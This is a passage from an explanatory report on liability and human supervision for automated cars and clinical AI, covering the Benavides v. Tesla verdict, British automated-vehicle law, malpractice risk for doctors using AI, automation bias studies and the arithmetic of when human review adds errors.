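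The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, it checked their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and it did not brake for obstacles outside the lane. One of their experts was Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser. Tesla (2025) replied in a motion after the trial that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that punishing manufacturers for reckless driving would discourage them from adding safety features.

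The point about the accelerator is strong because a better system might not have changed the outcome. The point about discouraging safety features is weaker. The victims' lawyers wanted Tesla to monitor drivers more closely and limit where they could use Autopilot, and neither change would have removed a safety feature. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped roads and used a camera to monitor the driver.

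Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber has asked the court to throw out the verdict, and the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

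Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the judgment reversed. Failing that, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The $200 million punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but only 1.6 times the full amount. The cap would therefore lower the award only if the court applied it to Tesla's share, in which case Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

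Tesla has since settled other cases before they reached a jury. In September 2026 it settled one over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). The terms are confidential. A settlement like this compensates the family but does not decide who was at fault, so other drivers and manufacturers learn little from it.

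### How people divide blame between drivers and machines

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described a car that kills a pedestrian while a human and a machine share control. They asked people to rate how much blame and causal responsibility each driver deserved. In some versions, one driver was steering correctly and the other swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the driver who swerved, and they did not blame the human (53 points on average) significantly more than the machine (50) for this mistake.

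In other versions, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in. People blamed the human more than the machine, by 13 to 17 points in the two main experiments. The machine got 76 points of blame when it was driving alone and 60 when it made the same mistake with a human as its backup. Putting a person in the car therefore reduced the blame on the machine and its maker.

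Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with the makers of partly automated cars, and that federal regulation might have to make up for it. The Benavides jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver, as the experiments would suggest, but it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which is not lenient. Real jurors hear weeks of evidence about what a company knew and how it advertised its product, which a short written scenario leaves out. But a single verdict can't refute the prediction, especially when Tesla settles so many other cases.

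Blame can also move to the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 199 Americans cases in which generative AI had contributed to an injury or loss, such as a scam using a cloned voice or a harmful weight-loss plan. None involved driving. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, and 36% of them put some on the AI. They were then told that software is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and were asked to divide the fault again. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim and not to the company.

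A small shift in blame can decide whether a victim receives anything. A few American states still follow a rule called contributory negligence, which bars victims from compensation if they are even slightly at fault. If a juror moves 1% of the fault from the software to the victim, a $100,000 award falls to zero. Study participants who were taught such rules and shown the sums rarely changed their fault percentages enough to avoid that result.

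### Britain's alternative

British law sets out in advance who is responsible for how an automated car drives. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every car that the government authorizes to drive itself must have a company, called the authorized self-driving entity, that takes on this responsibility. Prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", with offenses such as speeding or dangerous driving that occur while the system is driving. The user-in-charge still has duties such as having insurance, and must take over if the system gives enough warning that they need to. After that, the user has an ordinary driver's legal responsibilities again. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

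The company can face fines, orders to fix the car and the loss of its authorization. Withholding safety information from the government or giving it false information is a crime. Unlike a driving conviction, these penalties affect the people who can change the software.

The immunity would not have helped either American driver, however. McGee was using driver assistance, which under British law leaves the driver fully responsible. Vasquez was testing a prototype that no government had authorized to drive itself. The Act protects people from blame for a system only once officials have decided that it no longer needs watching, so people who supervise unfinished or partial automation are still in the moral crumple zone. The Act does restrict how companies may market driver assistance, which addresses part of the complaint against Autopilot.

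An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victims, including the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Injured pedestrians must show that the car caused the accident, but they don't have to find the fault in its code or hire an expert to argue with the company's engineers. They may receive less if they were partly to blame.

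New Zealand goes further with a full no-fault system. A public fund covers almost every kind of accidental injury, and in return injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. Payments are quicker and more predictable than damages from a lawsuit. But a company whose product injures people may pay no more than its careful competitors, unless the fund charges by risk or recovers its costs from those at fault. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over evidence, so a no-fault system needs another way to find out what went wrong.

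### Doctors, hospitals and vendors

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to prove that the doctor gave substandard care and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same situation. Using AI does not lower this standard. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's health ministry, for instance, treats diagnostic AI as a tool and leaves the final responsibility with the physician.

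Hospitals are often liable for the mistakes of doctors they employ. They can also be liable for their own negligence if they choose a poor system, fail to maintain it or don't train staff to use it. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed more than 800 American lawsuits involving software for a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and found few that dealt with modern AI. They advised hospitals to match their caution to the risk of each tool, based on how likely its errors are, how likely someone is to catch them and how much harm they would do. They also suggested that hospitals use their bargaining power to make vendors accept more of the liability.

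Vendors are harder to sue. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and even when they do, a patient usually has to identify a defect and show that a safer design was possible. This is difficult when nobody can trace the model's reasoning, a problem that *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* also raises for negligence claims. Japanese product liability law generally doesn't cover software supplied over the internet, Ueda and colleagues write, though a vendor may still be liable for failing to explain its system's limits. By contrast, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026, explicitly holds software makers liable for defects without proof of negligence.

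Contracts can then shift the cost again. Saenz and colleagues point out that a vendor may negotiate a limit on what it owes a hospital, or require the hospital to cover claims that result from mistakes by hospital staff. A hospital that has signed such terms may have to pay for a fault it could not have found.

### Sued for following, sued for overriding

Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out in 2019 when a doctor who uses AI would be liable under American law. The AI may recommend standard care or something unusual, its advice may be right or wrong, and the doctor may follow or reject it. That makes eight combinations:

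| AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right | No harm | Harm, **liable** |
| Standard care, wrong | Harm, not liable | No harm |
| Unusual care, right | No harm | Harm, not liable |
| Unusual care, wrong | Harm, **liable** |  No harm |

On this analysis, a doctor is liable only when the patient is harmed and did not get standard care, whatever the AI advised. A doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives standard care is therefore not liable, even if the advice was better and the patient is harmed. This gives doctors a reason to ignore the advice that might make AI worth having.

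Jurors may judge doctors less harshly for accepting an AI's standard recommendation than for rejecting it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults to imagine being jurors in the case of a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.45 and those who rejected it scored 4.74. When it had recommended an unusual dose, the scores did not differ meaningfully, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. German doctors, whose opinions carry great weight in German malpractice cases, gave broadly similar answers.

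So following unusual advice from an AI may be less risky than Price, Gerke and Cohen feared. But the differences are small, and participants rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict. They were also told that the AI was the hospital's routine system, which probably made relying on it seem more normal. Even so, agreeing with the AI never significantly lowered doctors' ratings in this experiment, and disagreeing sometimes lowered them.

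That incentive will grow as AI improves. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued that once software is clearly better at a diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use it. A doctor who overrode it and turned out to be wrong would have a very weak defense. They feared that doctors would stop contributing their own judgment and that nobody would be left who could notice the machine's mistakes, so they proposed that the law require a doctor's meaningful participation in diagnosis. But this would also keep a doctor in place to take the blame, whether or not that participation made diagnoses more accurate. According to Wachter's account in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Mello has asked whether it is fair to make a doctor supervise a system that was right the last 20 times and then sue the doctor when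 it fails.

Doctors disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favored sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer. Experience using AI may ease some of doctors' worry about it. Radiologists in a British hospital study, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, were at first wary of disagreeing with software that prioritized chest X-rays, but soon became comfortable overriding it.

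Courts have had little chance to settle these questions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The review recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice. These records would protect a careful doctor in court and show the hospital where its doctors reject the software's advice.

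### Should the maker pay?

When software acts without a clinician's approval, there may be no doctor who could have prevented the mistake. This supports Michael Abramoff's rule that the maker should carry the medical liability. Primary care clinics use LumineticsCore, the eye test from Abramoff's company, because their staff can't diagnose the disease from a retinal image. This means the staff can't check the test's result. The maker designed the system, knows its error rate and can spread the cost of mistakes over every test it sells. The AMA has taken a similar position, which also serves its members' interests.

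This is the medical counterpart of the British rule for cars, and the reasoning is sound as long as the maker controls the result. The maker may not control it if a clinic takes blurred photographs, tests patients outside the approved group or fails to tell someone about a positive result. The maker should answer for the software's decision, and the clinic for what happens before and after it. The promise also does little for injured patients if a small company has no insurance to pay them and goes bankrupt after its first serious error. A regulator could require companies to have insurance before permitting them to operate, and Utah has written liability terms into its agreements with prescribing companies.

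Ueda and colleagues propose that medicine go beyond deciding which party to sue and borrow three measures from the debate about automated driving. Medical societies, working with regulators, vendors and patients, would write and update clear standards so that everyone knew their duties beforehand. Specialist investigators would collect and share information about accidents and near misses. Insurance or a common fund would pay injured patients quickly, without proof of negligence, and then recover the cost from those responsible. One of the institutions behind the paper, LPIXEL, makes medical imaging AI and could benefit from a system that relies less on lawsuits.

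Ueda and colleagues acknowledge that medicine is less well defined than driving, because patients' bodies, diseases and values vary so much. The proposal for accident investigation probably transfers best to medicine, since it doesn't depend on who pays. Compensation is harder to transfer. After a crash, there is usually a known time and place, a damaged car, a recording and compulsory insurance. When a patient gets worse, the software, the doctor or a delay in treatment may have caused the harm, or the illness may simply have progressed.

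Suppose software misses a cancer in 100 patients. With prompt treatment, 40 would have survived, but because of the delay only 10 do. The error caused 30 of the 90 deaths, but nobody can tell which 30. For each patient who died, the chance that the error was the cause is one in three. Courts normally require a cause to be more likely than not, so all 90 families could lose and the maker would pay nothing.

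Some American states allow a claim for the lost chance of survival itself. Each family would then receive a third of the full damages, and the maker would pay for 30 deaths in total, which is the right amount. But the calculation requires the survival rates with and without the delay, which are unknown for many conditions.

A no-fault compensation fund would still face this difficulty. It wouldn't have to establish negligence, but it would have to separate injuries caused by medical care from the effects of disease, or else pay everyone whose illness gets worse. New Zealand's fund, which covers treatment injuries, has to make this distinction. The distinction would be easiest to make for software that makes a single recorded decision, such as a reading of a retinal photograph, because independent specialists could re-examine the same image. If a chatbot had advised a patient over several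 months, investigators might never establish whether any of its answers caused the injury, or which one did.

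## Human supervision: whether a person watching makes the system safer

Keeping a doctor in charge of clinical AI gives an injured patient somebody to sue, but it protects patients only if the doctor catches the software's mistakes. Most policy assumes that doctors will. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, an article in The BMJ. For this to work, the person in the loop must:

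- pay attention
- be able to tell when the machine is wrong
- have time to act
- override the machine rightly more often than wrongly

Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarizes a paper by researchers at Duke and the Dutch hospital Erasmus MC, adds that the person needs the authority to challenge the machine and a practical way to intervene. Carmakers faced all of these problems before hospitals did.

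### Drivers with little to do

Driver assistance rarely fails in an ordinary hour of driving, so drivers have little to do and tend to stop watching closely. A 2020 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed volunteers who spent a month driving a Volvo that could steer and control its own speed. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of inattention, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

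A driver who looks up still has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful. In a 2017 experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 miles per hour, and asked them to take over when nothing was wrong. They took between 2 and 26 seconds to take control, and a car at that speed covers half a mile in 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but they have less time to choose the right response.

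Those drivers at least got a signal. Driver assistance often gives none, because software can't warn of a hazard it fails to recognize. Uber's test car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but it kept misclassifying her and sounded an alert only a fifth of a second before the impact. That was too late for a driver relying on the alert to stop, though one watching the road might have stopped in time.

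Drivers can also struggle to override a machine they know is wrong. In *The future of AI in critical care is augmented, not artificial, intelligence*, Vincent Liu (2020) described switching on a Tesla's driver assistance for the first time and being unable to switch it off. When Liu turned the wheel hard, the car steered back toward a concrete barrier. Liu regained control only by stopping on a busy highway. This is one person's account of an older car. Liu, who studies critical care, took it as a warning that clinicians need training before they share control with software.

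Waymo gave up on human supervisors early. Around 2013, when it was still part of Google, it lent employees cars that drove themselves on the freeway, told them to watch the road and filmed them. Some napped, put on makeup or played with their phones, and one turned around at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat. Waymo decided that warnings would not fix this, because users would pay less attention as the software improved. It set out instead to build a car that never needed a person to take over.

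Waymo still put trained drivers in its cars during testing, but it meant this supervision to be temporary. Supervision works better when employees do it than when customers do, because an employer can limit shifts, monitor attention and put two people in the car. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months before the Tempe crash.

### Remote staff

Driverless cars still get some human help. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, and roughly 340 miles of driving for every hour an agent works. The agents could not watch all of that driving, and Waymo does not require it. The software sends them a question when it is uncertain, and their answer is advice that "the system can decide to use or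 reject", according to a Waymo letter quoted by Futurism. About half the agents are in the Philippines. Only a US team that responds to crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

This arrangement avoids the attention problem, since each question gives the agent a definite task. It also limits what agents can catch, because software that misclassifies a closed lane as open sends no question about it.

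Requests can also arrive all at once. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic signals, and some sent requests for confirmation first. Stanford CIS, a law school research center, quotes Waymo as saying that the spike in requests created a backlog and delayed responses. Some robotaxis blocked others. A staff of 70 that can handle cars needing help independently may be far too small when one event affects hundreds of them.

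Critics doubt that the remote agents only give advice. Waymo told a Senate hearing that the vehicle is "always in charge" of the driving, but Koopman points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person could still be doing some of it. If agents do some of the driving, they may need American licenses, and their mistakes belong in the safety record. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote staff in 2026. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office says a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The companies also decide for themselves how much connection delay is safe.

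### Doctors who accept wrong answers

A doctor reviewing a scan has more time than a driver to catch an automated system's errors, but can still fail to recognize them. Even experienced specialists show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram that they believed came from AI, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

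*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes several similar experiments. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians on written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73% without help, only about 3 percentage points higher with accurate predictions from a model, and 11.3 points lower with predictions from a systematically biased one. Showing clinicians which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on is a common proposal for making AI easier to check, but it recovered little of the loss.

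Training is another common proposal. In a 2026 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each physician then worked through six cases. Those with access to accurate AI suggestions throughout scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those for whom three of the suggestions contained errors scored 73.3%. In one case, the flawed suggestion cited a muscle test that did not appear in the patient's record, so an attentive reader could have caught it. Every physician took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that physicians were still susceptible to flawed suggestions after 20 hours of training.

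Doctors could instead commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The evidence from 2026 on whether this helps is mixed. In a study by Stanford and Microsoft, 70 American physicians scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when they gave it, a difference that chance could explain. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds with an AI that became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgment first did not make them more accurate overall.

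The Stanford and Microsoft trial also suggested that a physician's opinion can influence the AI's. When the AI had already seen a physician's three diagnoses, it included all three in its own list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. So a doctor who enters a theory and asks for a second opinion may get the same theory back and feel more certain of it. The analysis covered only 58 exchanges, and the researchers had not planned it as a main test.

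### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers need to be able to do the task themselves, and using AI may erode that ability. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centers that introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies, then used it on some days and not on others. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived, but in only 22.4% of the 648 performed without it in the three months after.

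The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or never use it, so something else may have caused the drop. Workload is one possibility, because the centers performed many more colonoscopies in the second period and tired doctors miss things. But the drop is large for such a short time, and all 19 doctors were experienced.

Losing a skill matters if someone will still need it. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a reassuring precedent from surgery. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, once worried that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because the newer techniques can deal with most complications. The precedent is weaker for doctors who supervise AI, because a better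 technique can replace an old one, but supervisors still have to recognize the AI's errors. Hospitals will also need doctors who can work unaided during power failures and cyberattacks, as Emanuel himself acknowledged in an interview (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

AI doesn't have to weaken skills, though. Bihorac describes a Chinese trial with medical students in which one AI gave answers on request and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after losing the tools, 24.6% of those who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The students faced only one such case, and the analysis left out more than a fifth of those who enrolled. Still, on this evidence, students who could ask the AI for answers did no worse afterward than those who had worked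 without AI.

### When review starts to do harm

Reviewers sometimes accept wrong outputs and sometimes override correct ones. Because a good system produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones, overriding even a small fraction of the correct ones can cancel the benefit of review.

Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of the errors but overrides 1% of the correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the system makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 100 of them but overrides 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs, leaving 198 errors. Paying someone to review every case therefore reduces the hospital's error rate from 2% to 1.98%.

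In general, if the system's error rate is e, the share of errors caught is c and the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden is w, then

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces the number of errors only if ec > (1 − e)w, or equivalently e > w / (c + w). In this example the threshold is 0.01 / 0.51, or 1.96%, and when e is below it, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

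| System's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 500 | 250 | 95 | 345 |
| 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

The reviewer prevents 41% of errors in the top row but makes errors ten times as common in the bottom row. Emanuel made this argument to Southwick about an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Patients under this reviewer face an error rate of about 1%, however good the system becomes.

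The calculation assumes that reviewers' behavior won't change as the system improves, but it probably will. They may override the system less as they come to trust it. But they may also catch a smaller share of its errors, because errors become rarer and the easy ones disappear first. If skill loss cut the share caught from 50% to 40%, the threshold would rise from 1.96% to 2.4%.

Real reviewers may do much worse than the one in the example. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists caught 46% of the wrong suggestions, close to the assumed half, but they also departed from about 18% of the correct ones, compared with the assumed 1%. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than 28% of cases. That threshold is too pessimistic for a clinic, because neighboring ratings on the scale can lead to the same treatment, but 1% still seems too low for difficult judgments.

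Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the system errs in 1% of cases, the reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 99. Review is still worthwhile if the average error removed would have done more than twice as much harm as the average error added. A hospital can make this more likely by letting reviewers order another test but not cancel one the system recommends, so that a wrong override leads to an extra appointment rather than a missed cancer.

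Another improvement is to have people review only the doubtful cases, as the remote staff of driverless cars do. Suppose the system that makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases flags 1,000 cases as uncertain, and those include 160 of the errors. The same reviewer now catches 80 errors and introduces about 8 new ones. That leaves 128 errors, compared with 198 when the reviewer checks every case, for a tenth of the work. The gain depends on the system flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong, because no one reviews the 40 errors it doesn't flag.

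### The case for removing the doctor

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and the Khoslas apply this arithmetic in a JAMA article from August 2026. Their argument has three main premises. The first is that AI already equals or beats doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. The second is that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. The third is that the gap between AI and doctors will grow, because AI keeps improving while doctors who rely on it lose their skills. If all three are true, requiring a doctor's approval for those tasks will make care worse.

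The article supports its first premise mostly with tests that used written cases or actors. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that Google's AMIE system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated encounters, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they worked on. In a test with 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians and spent 19% less on tests, though the physicians could not consult the colleagues, books or internet sources they would use in practice.

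One of the studies, a randomized trial published in 2023, did treat real patients. People with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin either with the help of a voice-based AI or under ordinary care. The AI group reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for the other group. Adjusting insulin suits automation because it is a narrow task with a numerical target, so the result is a poor guide to how AI would perform in the rest of medicine.

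The second premise comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It improved on people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported in Medical Economics, also found that teams of doctors and AI did not beat AI alone.

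In the same meta-analysis, people with AI did considerably better than people without it. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI assistant will probably improve their decisions, though those decisions may not be as good as the AI's own.

In a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, physicians using GPT-4 scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. The physicians gained almost nothing from an assistant that was much better than they were. The JAMA article attributes this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among experts. This is compatible with the evidence on automation bias, because the same doctor can accept wrong advice that looks plausible and reject right advice that looks odd.

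OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4 and o3, so these scores are out of date. Newer models make the first premise more plausible, at least for written cases. But they don't help doctors judge when to overrule the AI, and doctors still judged this badly in the 2026 trials of flawed advice. The article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and accepts that people will stay involved in surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures.

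Two of the four authors could profit if regulators accept the argument. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company whose chief executive is his son Neal. In another essay, Vinod Khosla disclosed an investment in a start-up his son co-founded, where doctors supervise AI assistants. Such a company would save a great deal of money if it no longer needed the doctors. These interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, but the meta-analysis came from MIT researchers who had no part in the article.

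### Replies from Ranji and Wachter

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that the studies measure the wrong thing. For decades, hospitals have tried to improve care by measuring processes, such as whether doctors follow guidelines, and have often found that better processes did not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* gives a recent example from Kenya, where a randomized trial tested an AI assistant in primary care clinics. Clinicians who used it documented diagnoses and treatment plans better, but treatment failed as often for their patients as for those of clinicians without it.

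The Kenyan trial supports Ranji's general point more than it refutes the JAMA article. It tested clinicians using AI, so Emanuel could reply that the clinicians failed to act on good advice. But nobody can assume that the AI alone would have done better, and finding out would take a trial that measured patients' health. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected similarly that AI's superiority in real medicine "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that there are too few real-world studies, and blames the lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment.

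Robert Wachter concedes more than Ranji does. He wrote that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene "may sometimes get in the way." He worried about who would select those facts, because patients often don't know which details matter. He cited an Oxford study in which laypeople using AI did much worse at diagnosis than the same AI did when given a written case. In the reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected that the participants were acting out somebody else's illness. One participant described "the worst headache" of a patient's life, a classic sign of bleeding in the brain, as just a bad headache. Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a real patient would not do that.

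That is a fair criticism of the study, but patients with real headaches also leave things out because they are afraid, embarrassed or confused. The AMIE encounters have the opposite flaw, since actors know their symptoms and report them when asked. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is therefore the 461 real visits in which AI took the history and its treatment recommendations were rated above those of physicians. However, Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that these were virtual urgent care visits for some of the simplest complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary. The researchers also didn't know whether the physicians had looked at the AI's recommendations, so the study can't show that physicians read good advice and changed it for the worse.

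Wachter now expects AI to learn to take a messy medical history well, but he still disagrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler about everything else doctors do. He compares doctors to a hotel doorman. A hotel that installs an automatic door instead may discover too late that the doorman also greeted guests, called taxis and kept out intruders. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas American doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year.

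Both can be right, because a doctor can stay involved without having the power to overrule every decision. An AI could set the insulin dose while a doctor finds out why the patient keeps skipping it. Patients would keep most of what Wachter values, and the doctor would have fewer chances to replace a correct dose with a wrong one. The remaining disagreement, over which decisions a doctor should be able to change, is narrower and has to be settled one task at a time.

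### Price's alternative to relying on individual doctors

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that AI is better than doctors. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), he argues that policymakers rely too much on individual clinicians to keep AI safe, and that clinicians are poorly prepared to do this. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price had earlier called the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm is bad at something, add a person who is good at it, and expect to get the strengths of both, but they may get the weaknesses of both instead.

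Some faults are also invisible to anyone who sees one patient at a time. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, includes Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers had trained it but failed at others. It had learned to recognize features of that hospital's X-rays that were unrelated to the disease. Someone comparing results across hospitals would notice the problem, but a doctor looking at one image could not.

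Often no suitable reviewer is available. Price told Michigan Law that if a tool can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to double-check it, "you just lost the value of the tool". The diabetic eye test that primary care clinics use is valuable because it needs no such check. Where specialists are scarce, a rule requiring expert review either keeps clinics from using the software or leads someone who can't judge the result to sign off on it.

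Where clinicians stay in the loop, Price wants hospitals to tell them exactly what their job is. Explaining a result kindly to a patient and checking its accuracy are different tasks that need different skills and amounts of time. Hospitals should also train the reviewers and monitor how well the reviewer and the software perform together. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) likewise says that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard without the right expertise and the power to act.

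In the longer term, Price wants developers to test their systems with little or no clinical oversight, in the kind of understaffed clinic where people will use them, and to have experts check random samples afterwards. These audits come too late to help a patient whose case the system got wrong. But they avoid the harm in the table, because the auditor doesn't change correct outputs, and they can reveal a fault that affects thousands of other patients.

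Reviewing every case still makes sense at the start, when nobody knows the system's error rate, as in Utah's prescribing pilots. To learn from these reviews, a hospital has to record what the system recommended, what the doctor changed and which was right. Without a record of which was right, the hospital can tell how often the doctor and the system disagreed, but not whether the doctor's changes helped.

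## Where medicine differs from driving

A hospital may have to wait years for a patient's illness to become apparent before it can tell whether a doctor was right to overrule the software. After a car crash, people usually know within seconds that something went wrong. Much of what has worked for driverless cars relies on such quick feedback.

### Harm that stays hidden

Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist. An ambulance comes, the police write a report, the company has to notify NHTSA, and within a few months the crash is in the company's injury count.

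In the same month, software reads a chest X-ray as normal when it shows a small lung tumor, and the patient goes home reassured. This error enters the count only if a doctor later finds the cancer, someone looks at the old X-ray again, the reviewer agrees that the tumor was visible, and the hospital reports the miss. With invented numbers, 100 such errors might shrink like this:

| | After one year | After five years |
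|---|---|---|
| Tumors the software missed | 100 | 100 |
| A doctor has since found the cancer | 40 | 80 |
| Someone has looked at the old X-ray again | 20 | 40 |
| The reviewer agrees that the tumor was visible | 16 | 32 |
| The hospital has reported the miss | 8 | 16 |

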